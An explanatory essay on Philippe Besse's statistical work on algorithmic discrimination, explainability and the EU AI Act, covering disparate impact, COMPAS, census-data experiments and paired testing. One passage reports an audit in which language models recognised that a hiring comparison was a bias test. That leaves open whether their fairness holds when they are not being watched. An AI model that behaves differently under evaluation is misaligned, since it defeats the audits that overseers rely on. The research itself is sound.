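# Philippe Besse on algorithmic bias, explainability and certifying AI under the AI Act

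## Who Philippe Besse is and which AI he writes about

Philippe Besse is a French statistician who studies how to measure discrimination by algorithms, how far anyone can explain an algorithm's decisions, and whether European law checks such systems well enough. He was professor of statistics at INSA Toulouse, an engineering school, and worked at the Institut de Mathématiques de Toulouse; by June 2023 he was signing as emeritus. He has also been a researcher with OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. He puts his code online under the name Wikistat, which is also the name of a statistics tutorial site he recommends to readers. He wrote several of his papers with a lawyer, Céline Castets-Renard. They go through statutes article by article and then ask what a statistician could compute to find a breach.

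Besse writes about what he calls everyday AI (*IA du quotidien*), meaning models that learn from past cases and then help someone make a decision about a person, such as whether to give them a loan, a job, insurance, medical treatment or release from prison. In *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"), Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018) excluded reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Go program AlphaGo, and the algorithms online shops use to adjust their offers, because mistakes there have less serious consequences. In *Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Health Field*, Besse (2020) set aside "strong" AI, meaning a self-aware machine, as science fiction. The first page of his 2020–2021 slides, *Risques Éthiques & Juridiques des Impacts Sociétaux des Algorithmes d'IA*, also excludes the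 technological singularity, Asimov's laws of robotics and the sociology of lost jobs. On the same page, he attributes to the computer scientist Yann Le Cun an estimate, made before ChatGPT, that everyday AI makes up 95% of AI applications.

A credit score shows how such a system works. A bank starts from its old files. Each one records what the bank knew about a borrower when it lent (income, job, size of the loan) and what happened afterwards: she repaid or she defaulted. An algorithm searches the files for the rule that best predicts default from the rest. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the rule gives every variable a weight *b*, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

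p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

The bank then tests the rule on files it kept out of the training and takes the share of wrong forecasts as its estimate of the error rate. The model computes a new applicant's score, *p*, and the bank refuses her if it is above a chosen threshold, say 0.1.

Statisticians used much the same equations in the 1930s, but mostly to explain something, such as whether a drug works or a fertiliser raises the yield. In everyday AI only the quality of the forecast counts, and nobody needs to know why a variable helps. Besse and colleagues stress that fairness depends on the criterion the designer tells the algorithm to optimise and on whose records are in the data, and that the mathematics alone does not ensure it. They also describe a feedback loop in which a model overestimates an applicant's risk, the bank charges her a higher rate, the higher repayments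 make default more likely, and her default then looks like proof that the model was right.

A sensitive variable is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. The bank can delete it from the file, but other variables, called proxies, carry the same information. Working hours are a proxy for sex, since more women than men work part time. Besse and colleagues mention shopping habits, opinions on social networks and location data. If recruiters in the past turned women down more often, a model trained on their decisions can continue to do so by using working hours. Deleting the sensitive variable also makes it hard to measure whether the decisions differ by sex. The French penal code's list of forbidden grounds includes surname and place of residence, two of the most obvious proxies for ethnic origin.

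### The 2018 paper

Besse and Castets-Renard wrote *Can everyday AI be ethical?* with the statisticians Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had just held a national debate on algorithms, and a commission under the mathematician Cédric Villani had delivered a report on AI to the government. The four authors left out privacy and competition, which they thought others had covered well, and examined the risks that a decision is discriminatory, that nobody can explain it, and that it is wrong. They considered each risk in light of the French and European law of the time.

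Under Article 225-2 of the penal code, refusing someone a job, a good or a service on a forbidden ground carries three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The victim has to prove the offence, including intent, which is difficult when the refusal comes from a model that nobody built to discriminate. The offence also concerns one person at a time. An individual claim is that this woman would have got the loan had she been a man, while a group claim is that women as a whole get fewer loans, regardless of the details of each file. The group claim can be true even when the individual claim is false, because a model that relies on working hours may give the same answer to a man and a woman with otherwise identical files and still refuse far more women than men.

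In their preprint, Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues wrote that French law recognised only the individual approach to discrimination. They corrected this mistake in the journal version, *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* (*Statistique et Société*, 2018), which cites a law of 27 May 2008 on indirect discrimination. That law covers any rule or practice that looks neutral but is liable to put some people at a particular disadvantage on a forbidden ground, unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The definition does not require intent. Besse and his colleagues found no French text specifying how large a difference between groups counts as a disadvantage, whereas American authorities have since the 1970s compared a ratio of success rates, the disparate impact, with a threshold.

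The rules on explanation were looser. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. But the exceptions are broad. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, such as a loan, when national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A borrower can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result. Besse and colleagues doubted that laypeople who consent by clicking a box online understand what they are agreeing to. The GDPR clearly mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, in the preamble. Its articles require only useful information about the "underlying logic", which can be very general.

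France went further, though mainly for its own administration. Since a law of 20 June 2018, a public authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must be able to explain to that person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm. The Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without human control and validation, nor on one whose workings it cannot disclose without breaching a legally protected secret. Banks have a lighter duty. They must give a customer who asks only the rules and main features of the processing, excluding any such secrets. The rules for public bodies also had gaps. The code of Parcoursup, the state platform for university admissions, was public, but each university could keep its own rules of deliberation confidential.

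The remaining risk is that a decision is simply wrong. Besse and colleagues wrote that neither French law nor the GDPR mentions the quality of an automated decision. That is slightly too strong, because recital 71 of the GDPR, which Besse quotes in later slides, calls on whoever runs the system to minimise the risk of error. But a recital guides the reading of a law and creates no duty by itself, and Besse is right in the slides that French law was silent. He and his colleagues propose publishing error rates, much as French polling institutes have to publish their margins of uncertainty. A 30% error rate that hardly matters in a Netflix recommendation is serious when a court predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the prisoner should at least know the figure. More data does not guarantee a lower error rate. Google built Flu Trends to track influenza epidemics through people's searches,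 but it ended up tracking media coverage of influenza, and Google dropped it in 2015.

The law set strong requirements on discrimination and on explanations from public bodies, but the techniques for meeting them were not ready, and the authors concluded that compliance would take major technological advances. The law required almost nothing on error rates, although anybody who trains a model properly already has one from the test data. The authors thought new legislation was premature, except perhaps for a duty to publish error rates. They wanted to give the recent laws time to work and, in the meantime, looked to codes of conduct and to independent labels that a company could earn by passing an audit, such as the one offered by ORCAA, the firm of the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

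### Law before charters

Two years later Besse had much less patience with codes of conduct. He writes in his slides that one law people can apply is better than dozens of ethics charters, partly because of companies' motives. Technology companies had been signing a common charter on beneficial AI since 2015, which Besse explains by their need for trust, since people who don't trust them won't hand over data, and without data there is no AI to sell. He points to the fall in Facebook's share price in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. He argues that companies exist to make money for their shareholders, so their good intentions will give way under financial pressure, and that users will trust a legal protection sooner than a promise. He still wants professional codes, but only to fill in what the law leaves open. His model is the code of Europe's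 official statisticians, because it also protects employees against political and financial pressure.

This is persuasive up to a point, but regulators can apply a law on discrimination by algorithms only if they can detect breaches. In 2018, Besse and colleagues openly wondered whether public regulators had the means to do so. If they don't, the law is not much more useful than the charter. Besse acknowledges this in the same slides, where he lists auditing algorithms and detecting breaches among the things on which everything else depends.

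### Le Point and La Croix

On 27 June 2023 Besse also took his case to the general press, signing an opinion piece in Le Point, *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !* ("Let's forget 'artificial intelligence'!"), with five others, among them the roboticist Raja Chatila and the magistrate Yannick Meneceur. It opens with two graduates with the same degree who apply for the same job. Khadija is married with a child, lives in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor department outside Paris, and lists oriental dance among her hobbies. Nicolas lives in the wealthy seventh arrondissement and plays volleyball. Only Nicolas gets an interview, and Khadija learns that software had helped the recruiters choose. Her address and hobby are the kind of proxies that worried Besse in 2018.

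The signatories ask the legal question of whether that software counts as "AI" under the regulation that the EU was then negotiating. If it doesn't, the regulation's checks won't help Khadija. They blame the term, which they think spread because of marketing and encourages fantasies. They argue that people wouldn't accept a difficult court judgment based only on "mathematical or statistical processing", but start to dream or panic when it is called "artificial intelligence". They prefer "algorithmic decision-support system", in line with advice from France's human rights commission in April 2022. They note that traffic law refers to land motor vehicles, so lawyers don't have to discuss the hovering cars in *Star Wars*.

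The EU's legislators kept the term and adopted the AI Act in 2024. It is not obvious how much harm this did, because Khadija's protection depends on which software the legal definition covers, and a law on "algorithmic systems" would have needed a definition too. The signatories expressly declined to settle whether it should cover every program that sorts applications or only those that learn from data.

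The next article, *Intelligence artificielle*, went further. Besse wrote it with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier and the journalist Juliette Duquesne, and it appeared in *La Croix* on 14 May 2024. They complained that public debate keeps returning to machines that seize control or save humanity. The piece ranges well beyond statistics, from the brains of London taxi drivers to the water that data centres consume, but its main argument is close to Besse's papers. The three write that forecasts of when the artificial will overtake the natural distract people from more insidious dangers, such as errors and systematic discrimination in access to health care, jobs, education, justice and credit. They add that the AI Act does not provide for checks on such systems before deployment. Their claim that algorithms predict human behaviour unreliably needs different evidence from their claim that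 talk of losing control is a distraction.

### How well do models predict individuals?

In his slides, Besse supports the first claim by comparing an error rate of about 3% in image recognition with 30 to 40% for predictions of reoffending. The second figure comes from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Statisticians often grade such scores by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss gets 0.5, a perfect score gets 1, and COMPAS gets about 0.7. Besse and colleagues also report a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who asked people online with no legal expertise to make the same predictions. These people did about as well as COMPAS, and so did a simple linear model with only two variables. COMPAS draws on a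 detailed questionnaire, so if two variables work as well, the errors probably come from limits on what anyone can know about a person's future and not from the choice of algorithm.

Hiring looks similar. Besse cites a French model that rated job candidates from transcripts of their video interviews. It used data on 305 candidates selected from a pool of 607 and reached an AUC of 0.69. The model predicted a recruiter's opinion of the interview, which is presumably easier to predict than job performance.

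Banks and insurers find such scores worth paying for because, as Besse insists, predicting an average and predicting a person are different tasks. If a bank lends to 10,000 people, each with an independent 5% risk of default, it should expect 500 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. About 95% of the time, the total will fall between roughly 460 and 540, which is precise enough for setting an interest rate. But the bank doesn't know which borrowers will default. A mediocre score can therefore be profitable for the lender, while misjudged applicants bear the consequences.

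The first claim holds up fairly well for reoffending, where the evidence is best. Elsewhere, "unreliable" needs a comparison. The fair one is with the loan officer or judge who would otherwise decide, not with image recognition, because a photograph, unlike a loan file, already contains the answer. The people Dressel and Farid questioned were no better than the software, and judges may or may not be.

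### Is loss of control a distraction?

The second claim, about public attention, has much less support. Besnier and colleagues offer no evidence that people who worry about runaway machines worry less about unfair credit scores. The weakness of behavioural prediction does not help their case either, because a model's mistakes about borrowers are little guide to AI agents, which now write and run software on their own. To fear a loss of control, people need only believe that a machine may act in ways its operators fail to notice or cannot stop, not that it is conscious or foresees what humans will do.

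Several premises of the *La Croix* article also support the opposing view, that people could lose control of AI. Besnier and colleagues describe algorithms as black boxes and the race for ever larger models as a race without a goal, and they say money is flowing in before anyone has weighed the benefits against the risks. Some of the remedies would overlap too, since an audit before deployment is useful against both existing harms and a loss of control. Besse has good reasons to study credit scores and hiring software, where the harm is already here and a statistician can measure it. Those reasons don't depend on the larger systems being safe, a question that his work on everyday AI set aside from the start.

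## Measuring discrimination and testing for it

The simplest way to look for discrimination in a credit score is to compare how often it favours each group. A model satisfies statistical parity if its decision is independent of the sensitive variable, so that a bank using it approves women and men, for example, at the same rate. The disparate impact (DI) measures the distance from parity:

DI = P(favourable decision | protected group) / P(favourable decision | other group)

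A bank that approves 21% of women and 30% of men has a DI of 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission introduced the ratio in 1971 with a threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, which federal guidelines adopted in 1978. Under the federal text, which Besse, Castets Renard and Loubes (2020) quote in *Impacts & Risques des Algorithmes d'IA*, a DI below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. Agencies may disregard it if the numbers are small, and they may object to a DI above 0.8 if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice. Besse (2022) explains in *European Compliance of AI Systems* that an employer below the threshold has to justify its criteria on economic grounds. In France, the data protection authority and the Defender of Rights have only encouraged personnel departments to keep tables from which the ratio can be calculated.

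The DI ignores whether the decisions were right, so Besse wants two other measures beside it. One is the ratio of error rates:

P(wrong prediction | protected group) / P(wrong prediction | other group)

Models tend to make more mistakes about people who are rare in the training data, which was an early complaint about facial recognition. But two groups can have the same error rate and suffer from opposite mistakes. If the bank's errors about men are mostly loans to people who default, and its errors about women are mostly refusals of people who would have repaid, the ratio can be 1 while women lose out. Besse therefore also compares false positives (favourable decisions that turn out wrong) and false negatives (unfavourable ones that do):

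P(approved | would default, protected group) / P(approved | would default, other group)

P(refused | would repay, protected group) / P(refused | would repay, other group)

Researchers have proposed dozens of such indicators, and one software toolkit offers about 70. Besse chooses these because many of the others are strongly correlated with one another.

### Why a single number is not enough

A DI computed from a few hundred files depends a good deal on who happened to apply. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, complain that researchers usually report fairness measures as bare scores, and they work out how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. In large samples the rates in the DI are approximately normally distributed, and a standard approximation called the delta method gives the distribution of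 their ratio. If *a* and *b* are the favourable rates in groups of n₀ and n₁ people, the standard error is about

DI × √((1 − a)/(n₀a) + (1 − b)/(n₁b))

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Take the invented bank with its rates of 21% and 30%. If 100 women and 200 men applied, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 1.00, so the bank may be treating women very badly or no differently from men. With 10,000 women and 20,000 men, the same rates give an interval of about 0.67 to 0.73, and chance no longer explains a DI below 0.8.

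Besse and his colleagues apply this to German Credit, a public file that, according to *FETA* (2022), has about 1,000 records. The DI by origin is 0.77, with an interval of [0.68, 0.87]. Because the interval includes 0.8, they conclude that nobody can show that the bank discriminated. But the interval excludes 1, so the groups do fare differently, and the bank avoids a finding of discrimination only because the threshold is 0.8. With a small sample, the conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof, because neither side is likely to have enough data to meet it. The formal test in the same paper assumes that the DI is 0.8 or lower and clears a model only if the data contradict this. The German bank would fail that test, since an interval that reaches down to 0.68 can't establish a DI above 0.8.

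For COMPAS, the American reoffending score, Besse and colleagues found a DI of 0.71 [0.68, 0.74] between non-white and white offenders, using the records of 7,214 offenders. The whole interval is below 0.8, yet they call the level of discrimination low, which seems inconsistent with their use of the threshold for German Credit. They may have meant that the score adds little to a gap already present in the reoffending records, where the DI is 0.76 [0.72, 0.81]. They put more weight on the score's errors, which differ sharply by ethnic origin. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future reoffenders much more often than white ones.

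### The census study

In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), which *The American Statistician* published in 2021, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues tried these tools on about 48,000 records from a 1994 US census survey. The data, known as Adult Income, include each person's age, education, occupation and working hours, and fairness researchers have used them in hundreds of papers. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which stands in for a bank's judgement that an applicant can repay. About 24% do earn more than that. Before anyone trains a model, the DI in the data is 0.36 [0.343, 0.377] for women against men and 0.60 [0.566, 0.635] for non-white against white people.

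The team trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which means they split the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Gradient boosting gave the best predictions. For sex, all four models had a lower DI than the data, and for ethnic origin all but the decision tree did, so the models mostly widened existing gaps. All four classified low earners correctly more often than high earners, and this difference was larger for women. A woman who earned over $50,000 was therefore more likely than a man who earned that much to be wrongly classified as a low earner, the unfavourable outcome.

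The 2018 paper gives figures from a smaller version of the same data. The DI for sex was 0.36 [0.34, 0.39] in the records and 0.25 [0.21, 0.30] in the predictions of a logistic regression, which is clearly worse. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a DI of 0.32 [0.27, 0.37]. That interval overlaps with the one for the records, so the evidence that complex models widen the gap is weaker. In Besse's 2022 credit-score example, a random forest reproduced the gap without widening it.

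### Attempts to close the gap

Men outnumber women two to one in the census data, so Besse and colleagues first balanced the sample by drawing 16,192 men at random to match the 16,192 women. The results were much the same, as one should expect, because discarding men at random does not change the share of each sex that earns over $50,000.

Removing sex from the data had almost no effect on the DI either. In the 2018 figures, the DI of the logistic regression rose from 0.25 to 0.27, well within the margin of error, and that of the random forest stayed at 0.32. The models still had proxies for sex, such as working hours, occupation and marital status, even though the team had dropped a column that listed people as "husband" or "wife" before training them.

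They then turned to paired testing, the usual way to detect discrimination by employers in France. Investigators send two CVs that differ only in the sensitive variable, for instance through the name, and compare the replies. French courts have accepted such tests as evidence since 2006, and the labour ministry regularly commissions surveys with thousands of pairs. Besse and colleagues report a DI of 0.74 [0.66, 0.83] from one of these surveys. To find out whether the method works on an algorithm, the census team built a model that is certain to pass. It computes each decision twice, once with the applicant's real sex and once with the other, and gives the applicant the better result. Changing the sex on the form therefore never changes the decision, but the DI hardly moved.

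Proxies also explain this failure. When a tester changes only "female" to "male", the result is a man with a typical woman's hours and occupation, and the model refuses him too. In the 2022 example, this kind of test gave a DI of 0.90, although the regression's decisions about real women and men had a DI of 0.25. The census team suggest also changing the other variables to reflect how they differ between women and men. But then the tester has to decide what job and hours the applicant would have had as a man, and a bank can dispute that much more easily than a swapped name.

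A human recruiter who rejects everyone with part-time experience would also pass a paired test. But a recruiter reading a CV can hardly help noticing the name, whereas a programmer can easily withhold it from a model.

Training one model on women and another on men raised the DI, especially for the logistic regression and the decision tree, but only to about its level in the data. The team succeeded with a single model by leaving the threshold for men at a probability of 0.5 and lowering the one for women until the DI on the training data was close to 0.8. Overall accuracy fell only a little, partly because women are a third of the sample.

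This also led to many more false positives among women, because fewer women than men in the data earn over $50,000. In Besse's 2022 version, the shares are 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men. If a model approves 31.5% of men, a DI of 0.8 requires it to approve 25.2% of women. At least 13.6% of all women, or 54% of the women approved, would then earn less than the model predicts. At a real bank, some of these loans would end in default, at a cost to the bank and the borrowers.

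Separate thresholds also create a legal problem, which the authors mention but leave to others. A woman with a score of 0.4 may get a loan when a man with the same file and score is refused. Paired testing detects this difference in treatment, and the man would have the kind of individual claim the penal code recognises. The only remedy that brought the DI to 0.8 would therefore fail a paired test, and the model built to pass one left the gap unchanged.

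### Measures that conflict

Besse advises statisticians to look at all his measures together. They can't all equal 1, however, if the groups differ in how often they repay. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of these people whom the model approves, and *f* the share of the others whom it approves by mistake. The group's approval rate is

t·p + f·(1 − p)

If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men, both groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. Their approval rates can then be equal only if *p* is also the same, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. With *t* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1 and the census shares of 11.6% and 31.5%, the DI is 0.59. A model that never made a mistake would have a DI of 0.37. Besse and colleagues acknowledge that some definitions of fairness are incompatible and cite the statistician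 Alexandra Chouldechova, who in 2017 proved a related result about scores such as COMPAS. If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the people flagged by an imperfect score are equally likely to reoffend in either group, then the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

The choice between the DI and the error ratios depends partly on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes, which the error ratios treat as the truth. That is reasonable for a loan, which the borrower either repaid or didn't, but less so in hiring. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often, a model can predict lateness equally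 well for everyone and still put them at a disadvantage. The DI would reveal this, since it doesn't depend on the recorded outcome.

For the same arithmetic reason, the low DI that the census study found without the sex variable isn't enough alone to show that the models had reconstructed sex from its proxies, as the study infers. Working hours also affect income directly, and since far fewer women than men in the data earn over $50,000, any accurate model will have a low DI, whether or not it uses hours as a stand-in for sex. Lawyers face the same problem when they ask whether a neutral criterion serves a legitimate aim. *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking supervisor, accordingly defines algorithmic fairness as the avoidance of *unjustified* inequalities and notes that lenders have to distinguish between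 customers by risk to stay in business. A DI below 0.8 is a good reason to demand a justification, but it doesn't show whether there is one.

### The $50,000 line

Much of this rests on one old dataset. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) argue that it is unusual. In 1994 the median American income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. A model that predicts an income below $50,000 for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate on the whole dataset and 92.7% accurate on women, although models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

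Ding and colleagues traced the original survey and rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes. Varying the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 substantially changed both the accuracy and the gaps between groups. Equalising the groups' favourable rates reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Ding and colleagues measured gaps as differences between rates. The DI is a ratio, so it can rank the same gaps differently. With hypothetical rates of 35% and 65% at a lower threshold, the difference is 30 points and the DI is 0.54. At $50,000, the difference is smaller, at 20 points, but the DI is 0.37, which indicates a larger disparity.

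The figure of 0.36 therefore reflects a particular cutoff in 1994 American incomes, and there is no reason to expect the same figure from a bank. The finding that separate thresholds reduce accuracy only slightly is also in doubt, because the dataset's cutoff happens to fall where rates can be equalized with little loss of accuracy. The failures of removal and paired testing are more certain, because they follow from differences in hours and occupation between women and men, which don't depend on the cutoff.

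### Does the GDPR recommend removing sex?

The census study presents removal as a GDPR recommendation. This is wrong for sex, which is not one of the special categories of data whose use the regulation restricts. Besse and colleagues list these categories in their slides: ethnic origin, health, genetic and biometric data, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, union membership and sexual orientation. Under Recital 71, whoever runs a system should prevent discriminatory effects, and according to the study's own evidence, deletion does not prevent them.

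The criticism has more force for ethnic origin. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) describes a minimal reading on which the restriction covers only the direct use of sensitive data. A bank could then comply by deleting the ethnicity column and leaving every proxy in place. The paper adds that deleting the proxies too might make the model virtually useless. The restriction also makes discrimination harder to measure. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* that an employer who wants to check a hiring system for ethnic discrimination often doesn't know the applicants' ethnicity, and that the GDPR in principle forbids using such data. Nobody can compute a DI without it, which is why Besse welcomed the AI Act's permission to process sensitive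 data to detect bias.

### Paired tests of language models

In 2022 Besse called paired testing completely unsuited to detecting algorithmic discrimination where proxies are present. He was referring to models trained on tables, where a programmer can delete a column. Language models that screen applications usually read the whole CV, including the name, so paired testing can still detect discrimination in them.

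Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of CVs each. The CVs in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. For each CV, the model answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points [1.82, 2.43]. It gave the two CVs different answers in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it offered the interview to the candidate with the white name. None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Several favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points for a small Llama model, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap. Since only the name differed, a gap is strong evidence that the model reacts to the name.

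Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models sets of four applications that were identical except for the names. The models ranked them as equal every time, but they did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When the models were asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. The design can't show whether the rankings would have differed if the models hadn't recognised the test. When the researchers disguised the comparison among applications of varying quality, they still found no demographic difference that remained significant after statistical correction, though being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured.

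Neither experiment tests for discrimination through proxies, because the researchers gave every group the same mix of careers. A model that marks applicants down for part-time work would pass both. Hiding the names wouldn't solve this, because language models can still infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs, according to a review of earlier audits in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). To find out whether such a model turns away more women, an auditor needs its decisions on real applicants and a record of their sex.

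## Explaining a decision, and the trade-off with accuracy and fairness

An auditor with thousands of decisions can check whether a model refuses more women than men, but a woman refused a loan has only her own file and wants to know why. In his 2022 article, Besse writes that it is far too early to give designers a working procedure for explaining such a decision. He cites a review of the field with more than 400 references and expects a kind of natural selection among the methods. In the meantime, he sorts explanations by a few basic questions, which each field would have to adapt because explaining a refused loan differs from explaining a cancer diagnosis.

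Besse starts with who receives the explanation. A designer wants to find the cause of an error and fix it. If the model misjudges self-employed borrowers because the training data includes few of them, she can add more and retrain the model. A deployer, such as a loan officer, needs to know how to read the score and what he can tell the customer. How much he tells them depends on his professional ethics, the bank's commercial interest or a legal duty.

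An explanation can also cover the whole model or a single decision. A bank could truthfully say that its model gives most weight to income, and a well-paid applicant might still not know why the bank refused her.

Finally, it matters whether anyone can read the model. With a logistic regression, the officer can see from the weights which items in a refused file counted against the applicant. A small decision tree can be read as a short series of yes/no questions. Both stay readable only with a reasonable number of variables or leaves (the tree's end points). Besse treats all other learning algorithms as opaque.

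### Techniques for opaque models

One option is to imitate the model with a small decision tree that people can read. The designer runs thousands of files through a random forest, records which ones it approves, and trains the tree to predict those approvals. If the tree agrees with the forest on 95% of files, its rules are a good summary of the forest's behaviour. For the other 5%, the rules give a different decision from the forest's, and a customer can't tell whether her file is one of these.

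If no simple imitation comes close, the designer can at least find out which variables matter. She can shuffle one column, say income, so that every applicant gets somebody else's, and measure the accuracy again. If it falls from 86% to 78%, the model relied heavily on income. She can also "stress" the model by shifting a variable across the whole sample, for instance by raising the average income, and see how many more loans it grants. Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output goes with a variable X:

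S = Var(E[output | X]) / Var(output)

To estimate the index for income, she takes the average score at each income level and divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the scores. An index of 0.4 means differences between income levels account for 40% of the variance in the scores. If the input variable is sex and the output is the decision itself, the index is 0 exactly when the model satisfies statistical parity.

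Proxies make such measurements harder to interpret. Working hours and occupation are correlated, so shuffling the hours may barely reduce the accuracy of a forest that also uses occupation. Shuffling can also produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a surgeon who works five hours a week.

To explain a single decision, *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d'IA (AI Act)* (Besse, 2021), an earlier version of the article, mentions LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a linear model to the results. The weights show what would raise or lower the score of a very similar applicant. The deployer can also look for the nearest case with the opposite decision. A bank could then tell a customer "we would have lent you €12,000, but not €15,000", which the customer can act on. But which case is nearest depends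 on how one measures the distance between two files, and there are usually several candidates, so the bank can pick the one that reflects least badly on it.

Where none of this works, Besse falls back on stating the risk of error. His example is a diagnosis that depends on many opaque factors. A patient who knows how often the model is wrong can at least give informed consent. He also attributes part of the opacity to the subject being modelled. Living organisms involve many interacting variables and feedback loops, and a model simple enough to read could be badly wrong about them. This argument is convincing for biology, but credit files are much simpler. A complicated subject also doesn't guarantee that a complicated model will do better, as the two-variable alternative to COMPAS showed.

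### The 2022 credit score

Besse tested the requirements together on 45,000 of the census records, again using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for the ability to repay. He trained his models on 29,000 people, used 8,000 to tune settings such as the size of a tree, and kept 8,000 for the final test. The women in the data held jobs with less responsibility than the men did, although they had similar levels of education.

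The logistic regression classified 84% of people correctly and had a DI of 0.25. The random forest classified 86% correctly, and its DI of 0.36 was close to the 0.37 in the data, but nobody can read the reasons for a decision from its parameters. A decision tree with about a hundred leaves was more accurate than the regression but too big to read. When Besse pruned it to about ten leaves, its accuracy fell to the regression's level. He concludes that there is a trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

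The regression is easy to read, but it widened the gap more than the opaque forest did. Gilbert Saporta, a Paris statistician, says this shouldn't be surprising, because transparency is a property of the algorithm, whereas fairness concerns its effects on different groups. He was writing in *Équité en apprentissage automatique* (2022), the special issue of Statistique et Société that includes Besse's article. Besse still wants a readable model, because an American company with a DI below 0.8 can hardly justify its decisions without knowing how the model reached them.

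He then compares the errors for women and men, using figures that he attributes to the pruned tree:

| | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income in the data | 11.6% | 31.5% | 0.37 |
| Low earners wrongly approved (false positives) | 1.6% | 8.1% | 0.20 |
| High earners wrongly refused (false negatives) | 41% | 38% | 1.08 |
| All wrong predictions, as printed | 7.9% | 17% | 0.46 |
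| All wrong predictions, from the rows above | 6.2% | 17.5% | 0.35 |

The article gives 0.36 for the ratio of error rates, but 7.9/17 is 0.46. The other rows suggest where the slip is. The error rate for women should be

0.41 × 0.116 + 0.016 × 0.884 ≈ 0.062

The same sum for men gives 17.5%, which makes the ratio 0.35, close to the printed ratio, so the 7.9% is probably the mistake. The label may also be wrong, because with two men for every woman, these rates imply an accuracy of about 86%, which is too high for the pruned tree. In the 2021 version, Besse attributes the error rates to a "binary tree" and doesn't mention pruning, so they may belong to the large tree.

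His conclusion holds despite both problems. The tree wrongly approves low-earning men five times as often as low-earning women. As Besse sees it, the bank takes more risks for the benefit of men. The difference in false negatives also disadvantages women, but it is not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at the error ratio would miss the disadvantage to women, because their overall error rate is lower.

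The income gap between men and women probably explains part of this imbalance. A man who earns under $50,000 is more likely than a woman who does to have the long hours and senior job typical of high earners, so a model that applies the same rule to both will overestimate the man's income more often. Other percentages calculated from the same rates favour women. About 16% of the men the tree refuses are high earners, compared with 5% of the women it refuses.

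This also makes it less clear what stating the risk of error would mean. A bank could truthfully tell a refused woman that the model is wrong about 6% of women, that it refuses 41% of women with high incomes, or that 5% of the women it refuses have high incomes. The last figure is the closest to the chance that her own refusal was a mistake. The 41% is more useful to a regulator, and the bank would presumably prefer to publish the 6%.

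### Lowering the threshold for women

To correct the imbalance, Besse combines two remedies from the census study. He trains one model on women and another on men, and lowers the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.3 for the forests and 0.2 for the pruned tree. He chooses these values to make the false positive rates for the two sexes about equal on the validation files. He reports that this also brings the error rates closer together and raises the DI. He prefers the pruned tree with the lower threshold because it lets the bank explain its decisions to customers and take similar risks with women and men.

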